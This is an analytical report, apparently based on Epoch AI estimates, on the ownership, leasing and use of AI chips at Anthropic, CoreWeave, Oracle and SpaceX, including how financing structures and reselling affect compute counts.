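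By August, the first racks were going into data centres. The lenders expected to pay out about $24 billion of their $34.5 billion by summer 2027, so part of the order may arrive later than Tan's target implied. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic seems to have published how many chips have been delivered.

### Who holds title to the TPUs

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives the best account of the ownership. A special purpose vehicle called AI XPV Platform borrows from investors, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the debt, and the racks are the lenders' collateral. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, with a reported maximum exposure of $29 billion. In a default, Broadcom can take over Anthropic's lease or have the racks sold.

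For 600,000 chips, the $34.5 billion of debt is about $58,000 per chip, while the $21 billion of orders is $35,000 per chip. The debt may therefore finance more chips than the original orders, or equipment and costs that were not included in them.

The contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus describe a lease from Broadcom itself. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom quarterly fees for equipment. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of interest-bearing notes in place of cash. It is unclear whether this lease covers the same racks as the one from AI XPV Platform. Anthropic is the lessee in both, so neither lease by itself makes it the legal owner.

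Other companies own the buildings. Fluidstack, a data-centre developer and operator, is leasing 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity at five sites to house Anthropic's systems. At each site, a separate project company borrows the money to build, owns the building and rents it to Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Fluidstack also takes part in the joint ventures behind two of the sites.

Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site developed by TeraWulf, is the clearest example. Fluidstack leases the site for ten years, with options for two five-year extensions. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google can either pay the rent and take over the lease or pay to end it.

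| Role | Company |
| --- | --- |
| Chip designers | Google and Broadcom |
| Vendor | Broadcom |
| Chip owner, by legal title | AI XPV Platform, or possibly Broadcom for some racks |
| Site owners | Project companies backed by TeraWulf, Cipher, Hut 8 and two joint ventures that include Fluidstack |
| Operator | Fluidstack |
| Renter and compute user | Anthropic |
| Backer of most of the chip debt | Broadcom |
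| Backer of Fluidstack's rent | Google |

If both Anthropic and Fluidstack failed, Broadcom could end up in control of the chips and Google in control of the buildings.

Anthropic is arranging more buildings in a similar way. In August 2026, it set up Theseus Infrastructure with the fund manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Macquarie's funds and GIC will own Theseus, and Anthropic will be the main tenant, according to Macquarie (2026).

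### From Google's row to Anthropic's

Epoch AI's owners dataset credits Google with every TPU sold up to the end of 2025. If Epoch AI kept doing this, Google's total would eventually be about 1.4 million H100e too high, which is more than a quarter of what it owned at the end of 2025. Moving the TPUs that Broadcom delivers for Anthropic from Google's row to another row would correct this. TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google Cloud should stay in Google's row.

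The TPUs fit most naturally in Anthropic's row under Epoch AI's informal definition of ownership. Epoch AI already credits some technology companies with chips that belong partly to a special purpose vehicle. A count by legal title would put the TPUs under AI XPV Platform, which in practice means "Other". Either method would give the same world total and the same figure for Anthropic in the users dataset.

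Crediting Anthropic with the leased TPUs creates an inconsistency. Anthropic has long-term use of both the Rainier chips and the TPUs and holds title to neither, yet the count would put the Rainier chips under Amazon and the TPUs under Anthropic. The best justification is that Amazon has a cloud business, so when the contract ends it could use the Rainier chips itself or rent them to someone else. AI XPV Platform exists to finance equipment and has no such use for the TPUs. They are therefore closer to being Anthropic's, though a note beside the figure should say that they are leased.

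### The estimate of 1.19 million H100e

Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 starts from a power capacity of about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, used 52% of this power, and that Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, which provide about 977, used the rest. After a 1% adjustment to the Trainium figure:

average efficiency = (0.52 × 754 × 1.01) + (0.48 × 977) = 865 H100e per megawatt

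Anthropic's compute = 1,377 megawatts × 865 = 1.19 million H100e

The Trainium share is a guess based on the size of Rainier, but raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

The power figure matters much more. It comes from OpenAI's memo to its investors, and OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small, so any bias would probably make the figure too low. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

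Anthropic's spending suggests an error in the other direction. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, although the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, paid less for its Trainium chips and TPUs, or had a less efficient fleet. The two figures may also use different accounting methods.

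The prospectus allows a rough check. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, including $5.6 billion in the second quarter. That leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, an annual rate of $13.2 billion. Spending was rising fast, so the rate on 31 December 2025 was probably lower. Even at $13.2 billion a year, 1.19 million H100e would have cost only $1.27 per H100e-hour. If spending grew steadily from the reported $2.5 billion in 2024, it had reached about $10.7 billion a year by the end of 2025, which implies $1.03 per H100e-hour.

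For comparison, Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 for Nvidia capacity. Anthropic could well have paid less for Trainium chips and TPUs, but its spending fits more easily with a fleet in the lower half of Epoch AI's interval, which runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. Rainier makes a much smaller fleet unlikely, since Anthropic already had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e at the two Amazon sites and also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs.

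Anthropic's growth rate is less certain than its total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which implies growth of 5.7 times in a year. But the 2024 estimate is based on spending and the 2025 estimate on power, so some of the apparent growth may come from the change of method.

### Hosted inference

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models on their platforms. Anthropic pays for the compute and reportedly gives the cloud company about half of the revenue left after that cost.

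Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon and the compute costs $40. Anthropic records $100 of revenue, pays $40 for the compute, gives Amazon half of the remaining $60 and keeps $30. When Microsoft sold $100 of OpenAI's models under their pre-2026 terms, OpenAI recorded $20 of revenue and paid nothing for the compute. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated in April 2026, and OpenAI no longer receives any share of this revenue.

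There is a good case for counting this compute as the lab's. The chips run the lab's model and earn it money, just like the chips behind its own chatbot, which every estimate includes. Anthropic also pays for the compute. Leaving it out would make a lab look smaller only because its customers bought through Amazon.

The main argument against counting these chips as the lab's is that the lab may be unable to take them away from customers and use them for research. It also earns less from them than from direct sales. Payment is also a poor test of who uses the chips. Microsoft's chips did the same kind of work for OpenAI's models as Amazon's did for Claude, yet Epoch AI counts only Amazon's because the contracts differ on who pays. Since April, OpenAI has neither paid for Microsoft's chips nor received revenue from them, so the only remaining reason to count them as OpenAI's is that they run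 its models.

It makes sense to exclude hosted inference when forecasting a lab's research, but to include it when measuring how much compute the world devotes to the lab's models. A separate category for hosted inference would serve both purposes, and Epoch AI may create one if it finds enough data.

Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from hosted Claude models. If they took 20% to 40% of each sale, customers spent between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion on those models. Epoch AI estimates the figure at roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's inference revenue. Most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training that year, so hosted inference used about 10% of the total. If sales were $1.8 billion, hosted inference would have used nearly twice that share of compute.

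Hosted sales may have grown since. OpenAI claimed that Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 would be about $22 billion under OpenAI's accounting methods, which suggests that hosted sales made up more than a quarter of the higher figure. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. If hosted and direct sales need similar amounts of compute per dollar, hosted inference still used only about a tenth of Anthropic's total compute.

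Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models used up to 25% as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. The two labs' totals at the end of 2025 would change as follows.

| Rule | OpenAI (H100e) | Anthropic (H100e) | OpenAI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follow each lab's accounts, as published | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 times |
| Exclude hosted inference from both | 1.74 million | about 1.07 million | 1.6 times |
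| Include it in both | up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | up to 1.8 times |

All three rows assume that OpenAI's disclosed power leaves out Microsoft's hosting, which Epoch AI thinks is probable but not certain.

### Owned, leased and rented in Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's prospectus, part of the Form S-1 that American companies file before selling shares to the public, shows that it buys little equipment for itself. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Even if Anthropic had spent all of it on TPUs at $35,000 each, it would have bought fewer than 14,000.

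By 30 June, Anthropic had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. Its minimum purchase commitments, which include cloud contracts, had grown from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion. The filing's measures overlap, so adding them would count some obligations twice.

Under its newer approach, called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated data centres that partners such as Fluidstack run for it. The first opened in 2026. Anthropic mostly leases both the buildings and the chips, with $125.2 billion of payments due over five years, although Forlini describes the plan as Anthropic setting up "its own data centers".

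Anthropic commits to buildings before it commits to chips. Some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20 years, while its chip leases from Broadcom last five. A building can therefore hold several generations of chips, and each generation may have a different owner.

Press reports differ widely on the total of Anthropic's commitments, partly because Anthropic has amended the filing several times. Forlini's total from the first version was $542 billion to $567 billion, including $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amendment of 2 November put compute commitments at $895.4 billion. Eight days later, another amendment raised purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, to $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year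 to September 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

These totals are a poor guide to how many chips Anthropic will use, because they include buildings and power and run for up to two decades. Some of the planned capacity may also never arrive. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) identifies $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that include a right to terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this spending by September 2027.

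Suppliers' filings offer limited help in tracing the hardware. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts filed in 2026. Of 18 relationships, only those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX were named on both sides. Anthropic does not name Akamai, a cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion.

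## CoreWeave and other specialist GPU clouds

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and renting out AI chips is almost its entire business. Its customers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, which began renting from it in 2026. CoreWeave publishes the power capacity of its running data centres every quarter, so outsiders can estimate its chip fleet more directly than Google's or Microsoft's.

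A typical deal starts with a customer's contract. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, its contracts last about five years on average and are usually take-or-pay, so the customer pays for the agreed capacity whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave borrows against the contract and the chips, buys the chips, installs them in a leased building and repays the loan from the customer's payments. It keeps the chips when the contract ends, so its profit depends partly on how much it can still earn from them.

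CoreWeave owns the chips and runs the clusters, but it does not own most of its sites. In some buildings the landlord controls the backup generators, so CoreWeave might have to wait for the landlord to restore power after an outage. CoreWeave has begun to build some sites itself.

This model has allowed CoreWeave to grow very fast without making a profit. Its revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025, while its annual net loss doubled from $594 million to $1.2 billion.

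### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI uses the difference to work out how much IT power each new chip needed:

IT power per GPU = (360 − 70 megawatts) ÷ (250,000 − 53,000 GPUs) = 1,472 watts

Nearly all the GPUs CoreWeave added in 2024 were H100s or H200s, so 1,472 watts per GPU is a good figure for those two models. It is close to the figure Epoch AI uses for OpenAI's H100s. Dividing the 2024 totals would give 1,440 watts, but that average includes older chips.

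For 2025, CoreWeave published its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850, but not its number of GPUs. To estimate that number, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and allows 2,080 watts for a B200 and 2,258 watts for the newer B300. It also assumes that the deployment lag shrank during the year from a quarter to about five weeks. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts in the last quarter alone, and keeping the GPUs for that capacity in storage would have tied up around $4 billion.

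On these assumptions, CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs in 2025 and ended the year with 497,000, or 781,000 H100e. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e is probably too narrow, because it leaves out some of the ways the estimate could be wrong. For example, CoreWeave's megawatts might not all be IT power, or its mix of chips might differ from the market's.

Epoch AI checks its fleet estimate against revenue. If H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour, Blackwell chips rent for $3 and customers pay for 80% of the hours, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the actual $5.1 billion. But 80% is an odd assumption for a company whose customers mostly pay for idle hours too. At 100%, the same fleet would have earned about $6.2 billion. The check supports the rough size of the fleet but is too imprecise to rule out an error of 20%.

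A second check on CoreWeave's total, which used the H100e per megawatt at the Abilene campus, no longer works. In April 2026, Epoch AI believed that Abilene had 864 H100e per megawatt, which would give CoreWeave 734,000 H100e. Epoch AI's later figures for Abilene come to about 1,240 per megawatt, as expected for a site full of GB200s. That ratio is too high for CoreWeave, because about half of its GPUs were older models.

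The owners dataset gives CoreWeave 852,000 H100e rather than 781,000 because it adds chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed. Epoch AI describes this addition as 79,000 GPUs, yet its total number of GPUs rises by only 23,000. The 79,000 is probably a figure in H100e that Epoch AI labelled as GPUs. This is consistent with the power that CoreWeave was about to switch on, which was enough for roughly 27,000 to 37,000 Blackwells, or 70,000 to 90,000 H100e. The 781,000 figure is unaffected because it counts only installed chips.

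CoreWeave's capacity has doubled since then. It reached 1.5 gigawatts by the end of June 2026 (The Energy Mag) and over 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). If the extra 850 megawatts all went to GB200s, at 2,090 watts and 2.53 H100e each, CoreWeave added about 407,000 GPUs, or 1.03 million H100e.

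| Date | Running capacity | GPUs | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 360 MW | 250,000 | about 250,000 |
| End of 2025 | 850 MW | about 497,000 | about 781,000 |
| End of September 2026 | over 1,700 MW | about 900,000 | about 1.8 million |

The last row is a rough conversion because CoreWeave has also installed B300s and a few of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, which do a different amount of computing per watt.

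The company also reports more than 4.6 gigawatts of "contracted" power, including 1.3 gigawatts outside the United States. Nearly 2.9 gigawatts of this was not yet running in September, so estimating the number of chips from the contracted figure would overstate the fleet almost threefold.

### Microsoft and the other large customers

As it prepared to go public, CoreWeave disclosed that one customer had provided more than half of its 2024 revenue (Garfinkle, 2025, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*). Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to a passage from the annual report reproduced in *Wiki/Primary documents*.

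Microsoft paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion over the year. CoreWeave's fleet averaged perhaps 400,000 H100e in that time, so if Microsoft paid about the same prices as other customers, it was renting between 250,000 and 300,000 H100e. Microsoft owned more than ten times as much, so the contract mattered far more to CoreWeave than to Microsoft.

CoreWeave has since become less dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI together accounted for 65% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI accounted for at least 10%, so Microsoft's share was at most 55%. The change is clearer in CoreWeave's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to deliver, where the largest customer's share fell from 85% to no more than 35% during 2025. The contract with Meta and a $6.5 billion contract with OpenAI contributed to this drop, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure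 to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue*.

These percentages may understate CoreWeave's reliance on a single user. Microsoft does not publish how much of its neocloud capacity it uses itself and how much it rents to others. OpenAI rents from both Microsoft and CoreWeave, so it may use CoreWeave's chips both directly and through Microsoft. In that case, trouble at OpenAI would affect more of CoreWeave's revenue than OpenAI's own share suggests.

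Hyperscalers are CoreWeave's main competitors, but several of them also rent capacity from it, presumably because they cannot build their own fast enough. They could let those contracts lapse once they have enough chips.

### Counting one cluster several times

Reselling can inflate totals other than cloud revenue. Suppose a neocloud buys 100 megawatts of GB200s, which is about 47,800 chips or 121,000 H100e. It rents the whole cluster to a hyperscaler for five years at $1.2 billion a year, or about $2.90 per chip-hour. The hyperscaler then rents it to a lab for the same five years at $1.4 billion a year. These companies and prices are invented.

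| Figure | Neocloud | Hyperscaler | Lab | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips by owner | 121,000 H100e | 0 | 0 | 121,000 H100e |
| Chips by user | 0 | 0 | 121,000 H100e | 121,000 H100e |
| Advertised capacity | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 300 MW |
| Contract backlog on the first day | $6 billion | $7 billion | 0 | $13 billion |
| Commitments to buy compute | 0 | $6 billion | $7 billion | $13 billion |
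| Yearly revenue from renting out the cluster | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | 0 | $2.6 billion |

Only the first two rows each add up to the real cluster, and adding them together would count it twice. The neocloud that has the capacity, the hyperscaler that sells it and the lab that uses it can all truthfully advertise the same 100 megawatts. The developer that owns the building might advertise it too, which would bring the sum to 400 megawatts.

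The backlogs add up to $13 billion, although the lab will pay only $7 billion. Subtracting the $6 billion that the hyperscaler owes the neocloud removes the double counting. Real companies seldom disclose how much of their backlog they will fulfil with rented chips, so this correction is rarely possible. CoreWeave's backlog of $132.5 billion in September 2026 therefore overlaps with Microsoft's by an unknown amount.

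If the hyperscaler instead keeps half of the cluster for its own models, its backlog falls to $3.5 billion, and a count by user splits the chips evenly between the hyperscaler and the lab. The figures in the neocloud's accounts stay the same.

If a neocloud buys Nvidia's chips but a hyperscaler controls who uses them for five years, Nvidia would probably record the sale under "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", because the neocloud is the buyer. Growth in that revenue category therefore does not necessarily mean that computing capacity is spreading beyond the hyperscalers.

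### Types of neocloud

CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud. Lambda and Nebius each earn a small fraction of its revenue, although one industry analyst groups all three with Crusoe as "neocloud giants", according to Epoch AI. Crusoe's own fleet is hard to separate from projects such as Abilene, where it supplies the buildings and Oracle supplies the chips. The ranking would change if SpaceX, which now rents chips to rival labs, counted as a neocloud.

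CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. This is possible but hard to confirm. Epoch AI's "Other" category included a little over 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. If neoclouds owned more than half of that, their combined fleet was at least twice the size of CoreWeave's. The claim could then be true only if much of that capacity belonged to companies in other regions, some of them with government backing, or to the dozens of smaller neoclouds below the top 15.

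Specialist GPU clouds can also be divided into owners, which buy chips, and brokers, which resell capacity in other companies' data centres. A broker may have many customers and a large revenue but no chips, so a count by owner should exclude it. Many companies do both, and for them the useful figure is the share of their capacity that they own. This distinction does the most to prevent double counting, but companies rarely publish the figures needed to make it.

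A third approach is to rate how well the service works, as SemiAnalysis does in its ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds. CoreWeave, which has earned the Platinum rating twice, advertises that it is the only provider to have received it. Service quality affects how much useful work a customer gets from each chip, which H100e does not measure. But the rating doesn't indicate how many chips a company has or whether it owns them.

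Most of these comparisons come from companies that sell research. SemiAnalysis, Omdia and Bloomberg publish some findings for free but keep the detail for paying clients, so outsiders often cannot check how an analyst arrived at a market share. Epoch AI relies heavily on the free findings and warns that its own figures do not replace the paid research. The research companies' clients can also include investors and companies in the industry being studied. This does not prove bias, but a flattering estimate quoted by a cloud company is weaker evidence than the full study would be.

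### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

Nvidia supplies nearly all of CoreWeave's AI chips and also owns part of the company. It invested $250 million when CoreWeave listed its shares in March 2025 and another $2 billion in January 2026, according to vesperosint's *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days*. That gave it 47.2 million Class A shares, or 11.5% of the class. CoreWeave also has Class B shares, so Nvidia's stake in the whole company was about 9%. Its voting power is smaller still because the share structure concentrates votes with the founders.

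Nvidia is also a neocloud customer, using the capacity for some of its research, including work on its Nemotron language models. Its cloud division reportedly runs on capacity rented from Oracle and neoclouds. Nvidia has also agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave capacity that goes unsold before April 2032.

Epoch AI gives a strategic reason for this support. Helping neoclouds grow gives Nvidia more customers and leaves the hyperscalers with less bargaining power.

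Critics object that Nvidia is partly paying for its own sales, but its direct funding could pay for only a small part of CoreWeave's spending. Nvidia's $2 billion investment in 2026 equals about 5% of the $37 billion to $39 billion in capital spending that CoreWeave planned for that year. vesperosint overstates the effect of the $6.3 billion agreement in arguing that it means CoreWeave cannot fail unless Nvidia allows it. The whole amount would cover less than two years of CoreWeave's interest payments at the third-quarter 2026 level.

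The indirect effect may be larger, because lenders are more willing to finance a company when its main supplier has promised to buy any capacity it cannot sell. vesperosint believes that Nvidia's investment helped CoreWeave obtain an $8.5 billion loan in March 2026. CoreWeave's orders are therefore not fully independent evidence of outside demand for Nvidia's chips.

### The financing strain of autumn 2026

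CoreWeave's shares fell more than 40% in October 2026 as investors worried about an AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that yields on some of the company's bonds, the return a new buyer would earn, rose above 16%.

Demand was strong. Revenue for the quarter to September was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier. Managers said that prices had risen about 25% in July and a further 10% later in the quarter, and that older GPUs were renting for 30% to 50% more than in the previous quarter. These increases weaken the common argument that neoclouds' chips lose value before the loans are repaid. However, prices could fall again once more capacity opens.

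CoreWeave's financial strain came from its debt, which stood at $46.9 billion at the end of September. According to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026), its interest bill for the quarter rose to $846 million from $310 million a year earlier, contributing to a net loss of $709 million. Operating profit was only $379 million, even by CoreWeave's own adjusted measure. For the last quarter of 2026, the company expects at least $1.05 billion of interest and at most $847 million of adjusted operating profit.

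CoreWeave describes most of its borrowing as secured on particular assets and contracts, but Global Data Center Hub reports that $41.6 billion of the debt is "recourse", meaning that the lender can pursue CoreWeave for the rest if a cluster and its contract don't cover the loan. Losses on one project could therefore spread to the whole company.

In November, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the parent company would issue no more unsecured debt through 2027 at the yields investors were then demanding. CoreWeave instead planned a new loan tied to customer contracts, with a yield of 7% to 7.5% discussed in early talks. Lenders would apparently accept less than half the return they wanted on unsecured debt if they could rely on customers' payments rather than CoreWeave's general finances.

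Customers are also paying earlier. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, including more than $3 billion for capacity already running. Without customers' advance payments, its operating cash flow in the third quarter would have been about negative $150 million. Global Data Center Hub calls such payments CoreWeave's cheapest source of capital unless it gave discounts in exchange. CoreWeave has not disclosed any discounts, but customers who pay that far ahead would usually expect something in return.

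Wheatley reports that CoreWeave expects most of its capital for 2027 to come from customers and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. As at Oracle, prepayments do not change who owns the chips. After a loan default, however, lenders could take over chips pledged as collateral, while the lab renting them might continue to use them.

### Oracle as a hyperscaler or a neocloud

Oracle is hard to classify because it has the size of a hyperscaler but, in AI, much of the business model of a neocloud. It owned just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than CoreWeave but less than half as much as Meta. Nvidia apparently includes it among its five largest cloud and hyperscale customers. Oracle also has a large non-AI business in databases and general cloud services, so it could survive a fall in GPU rental prices more easily than CoreWeave.

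Oracle mainly rents out its AI chips' capacity, and it has no large labs or advertising systems like those of Google and Meta that could use the chips if customers left. It also leases its data centres. Its largest cloud customer is OpenAI, for which it equips the Abilene data centre. CoreWeave resembles Oracle on all three points, although its largest customer is Microsoft.

Investors also treat Oracle as a bet on AI infrastructure. They watch the price of its credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a company's failure to pay. A senior Morgan Stanley investment manager checked that price every morning, according to *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026). In April 2026, soon after investors bought a $14 billion note tied to a Michigan data centre for OpenAI, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost up to 1.77% of the insured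 amount a year (Treasury & Risk, 2026). That price still implied far less distress than CoreWeave's 16% yields in October.

Outside funding alone is a poor way to tell neoclouds from hyperscalers, because both use it and the difference in degree has been shrinking. Global Data Center Hub distinguishes hyperscalers, which pay for data centres from their operating cash, from neoclouds, which need outside funding. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle raised nearly $302 billion by selling shares and bonds in the period to 22 July 2026, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).

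The hyperscalers owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 if Oracle is counted among them, and about 66% if it is counted as a neocloud. Oracle would then replace CoreWeave as the largest neocloud. Grouping Oracle with the hyperscalers probably makes sense for a study of which companies buy the most chips, but it belongs with CoreWeave in a study of which owners would suffer most if a few labs stopped paying.

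## SpaceX, which built for its own lab and now rents to rivals

Unlike CoreWeave, which buys chips to rent them out, SpaceX entered the rental business with chips that xAI had bought to train and run its Grok models. xAI opened the Colossus 1 data center in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 2024, and the larger Colossus 2 nearby in late 2025. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. In May it began renting capacity to Anthropic, and in June it signed contracts with Google and Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-source models. Hundreds of thousands of chips went from captive use to rental within a few months, without moving or changing owner.

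SpaceX told investors that the contracts let it earn money from capacity it was not using. According to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, Bloomberg reported that slow connections and mismatched chips had made it hard to link Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres. Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, also points to weak demand for Grok, which had about 117 million monthly users in March 2026, compared with roughly a billion for ChatGPT. Both reasons probably mattered. A poor link would make Colossus 1 less useful for training across sites, but with enough demand, SpaceX could still have used it to answer Grok users' requests.

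### Three customers and their clusters

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX grew within two weeks. On 6 May, Anthropic took all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 GPUs, while xAI was to keep running on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). On 20 May, Anthropic's Tom Brown announced that the company would also use GB200 chips in Colossus 2, as HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* reports. SpaceX published the price the same day. Anthropic is to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

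By late September the maximum value of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX had risen to $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report cited in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October put it at $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings and finds that the contract still includes a right to leave on 90 days' notice, but that this right now starts later.

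| Contract | Monthly price | Runs until | GPUs and location | Earliest exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, June terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | About 325,000, in Colossus 1 and 2 | Early November 2026 |
| Anthropic, October terms | About $3.1 billion from December 2026 | 2029, month unclear | Undisclosed number | Early April and end of May 2027, under two agreements |
| Google | $920 million from October 2026 | June 2029 | About 110,000, probably in Colossus 2 | End of March 2027 |
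| Reflection AI | $150 million from July 2026 | End of 2029 | Undisclosed number of GB300s, in Colossus 2 | End of December 2026 |

SpaceX has apparently not disclosed which cluster Google uses. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, so Google's chips are most likely in Colossus 2 or Colossus 3, which is SpaceX's name for the building across the road from Colossus 2, just over the Mississippi border. Epoch AI seems to count the two as one data centre.

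Google could have cancelled if SpaceX had failed to deliver by the end of October, a deadline that included a month's grace. On 29 October, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Google as a paying customer, so Google evidently had not cancelled. A month later, Musk said Google wanted more capacity, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026).

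Measured AI lists two further customers, both hard to classify. The software company Cursor trained a model on Colossus 2 in exchange for data and joint work rather than cash. SpaceX then bought Cursor, and Epoch AI now plans to count Cursor's compute with that of SpaceX's own lab, SpaceXAI. The other customer, the US government, runs classified work at Colossus 2 and 3. At least some of this work uses a version of Grok, so it belongs with SpaceXAI under the rule that Epoch AI applies to Gemini and Google DeepMind.

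### How much of the AI revenue is rent

SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from $2.56 billion a quarter earlier (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Besides compute rental, the segment includes Grok and the social network X. SpaceX's prospectus divides AI revenue into "Advertising" and "AI Solutions & Infrastructure", and the second category appears to combine compute rental with sales of AI products.

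The quarterly report does give a minimum for rental revenue. One computing customer, listed as "Customer B", accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The amount is consistent with that, because it averages about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June price and the full October price.

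Reflection AI's contract adds $0.45 billion for the quarter, which brings identifiable rental revenue to about $5.5 billion, or 72% of AI revenue. Google had not yet started paying. Advertising averaged $0.46 billion a quarter in 2025, and if it stayed at that level, about $1.6 billion of AI revenue came from sources other than advertising and identifiable rental. AI Solutions & Infrastructure averaged only $0.34 billion a quarter that year. The rest of the $1.6 billion may include revenue from Cursor or from compute customers that SpaceX has not named.

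In the previous quarter, Customer B provided 19.5% of SpaceX's $7.8 billion revenue, or $1.5 billion, which was about 60% of AI revenue. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* therefore overstates the share from renting out GPUs when it attributes the AI revenue almost entirely to that business. The claim is closer to correct for the growth in AI revenue, which was about $1.8 billion over the year.

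SpaceX's AI business now earns most of its revenue as a neocloud. Musk was reluctant at first to lease out capacity, but over the summer the company discussed leasing some to Microsoft as well, according to The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. If SpaceX is the company that Nvidia moved into its Hyperscale category in August, Nvidia began counting it as a hyperscaler just as its business came to resemble CoreWeave's.

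### What is left for SpaceX's own lab

Epoch AI estimates the compute available to SpaceXAI in mid-2026 by subtraction:

1.4 million H100e owned − 0.28 million in Colossus 1 = about 1.1 million H100e

Colossus 1 has 200,000 Hopper chips and 30,000 Blackwells. Each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100e, so the site has 276,000 H100e, which Epoch AI rounds to 280,000.

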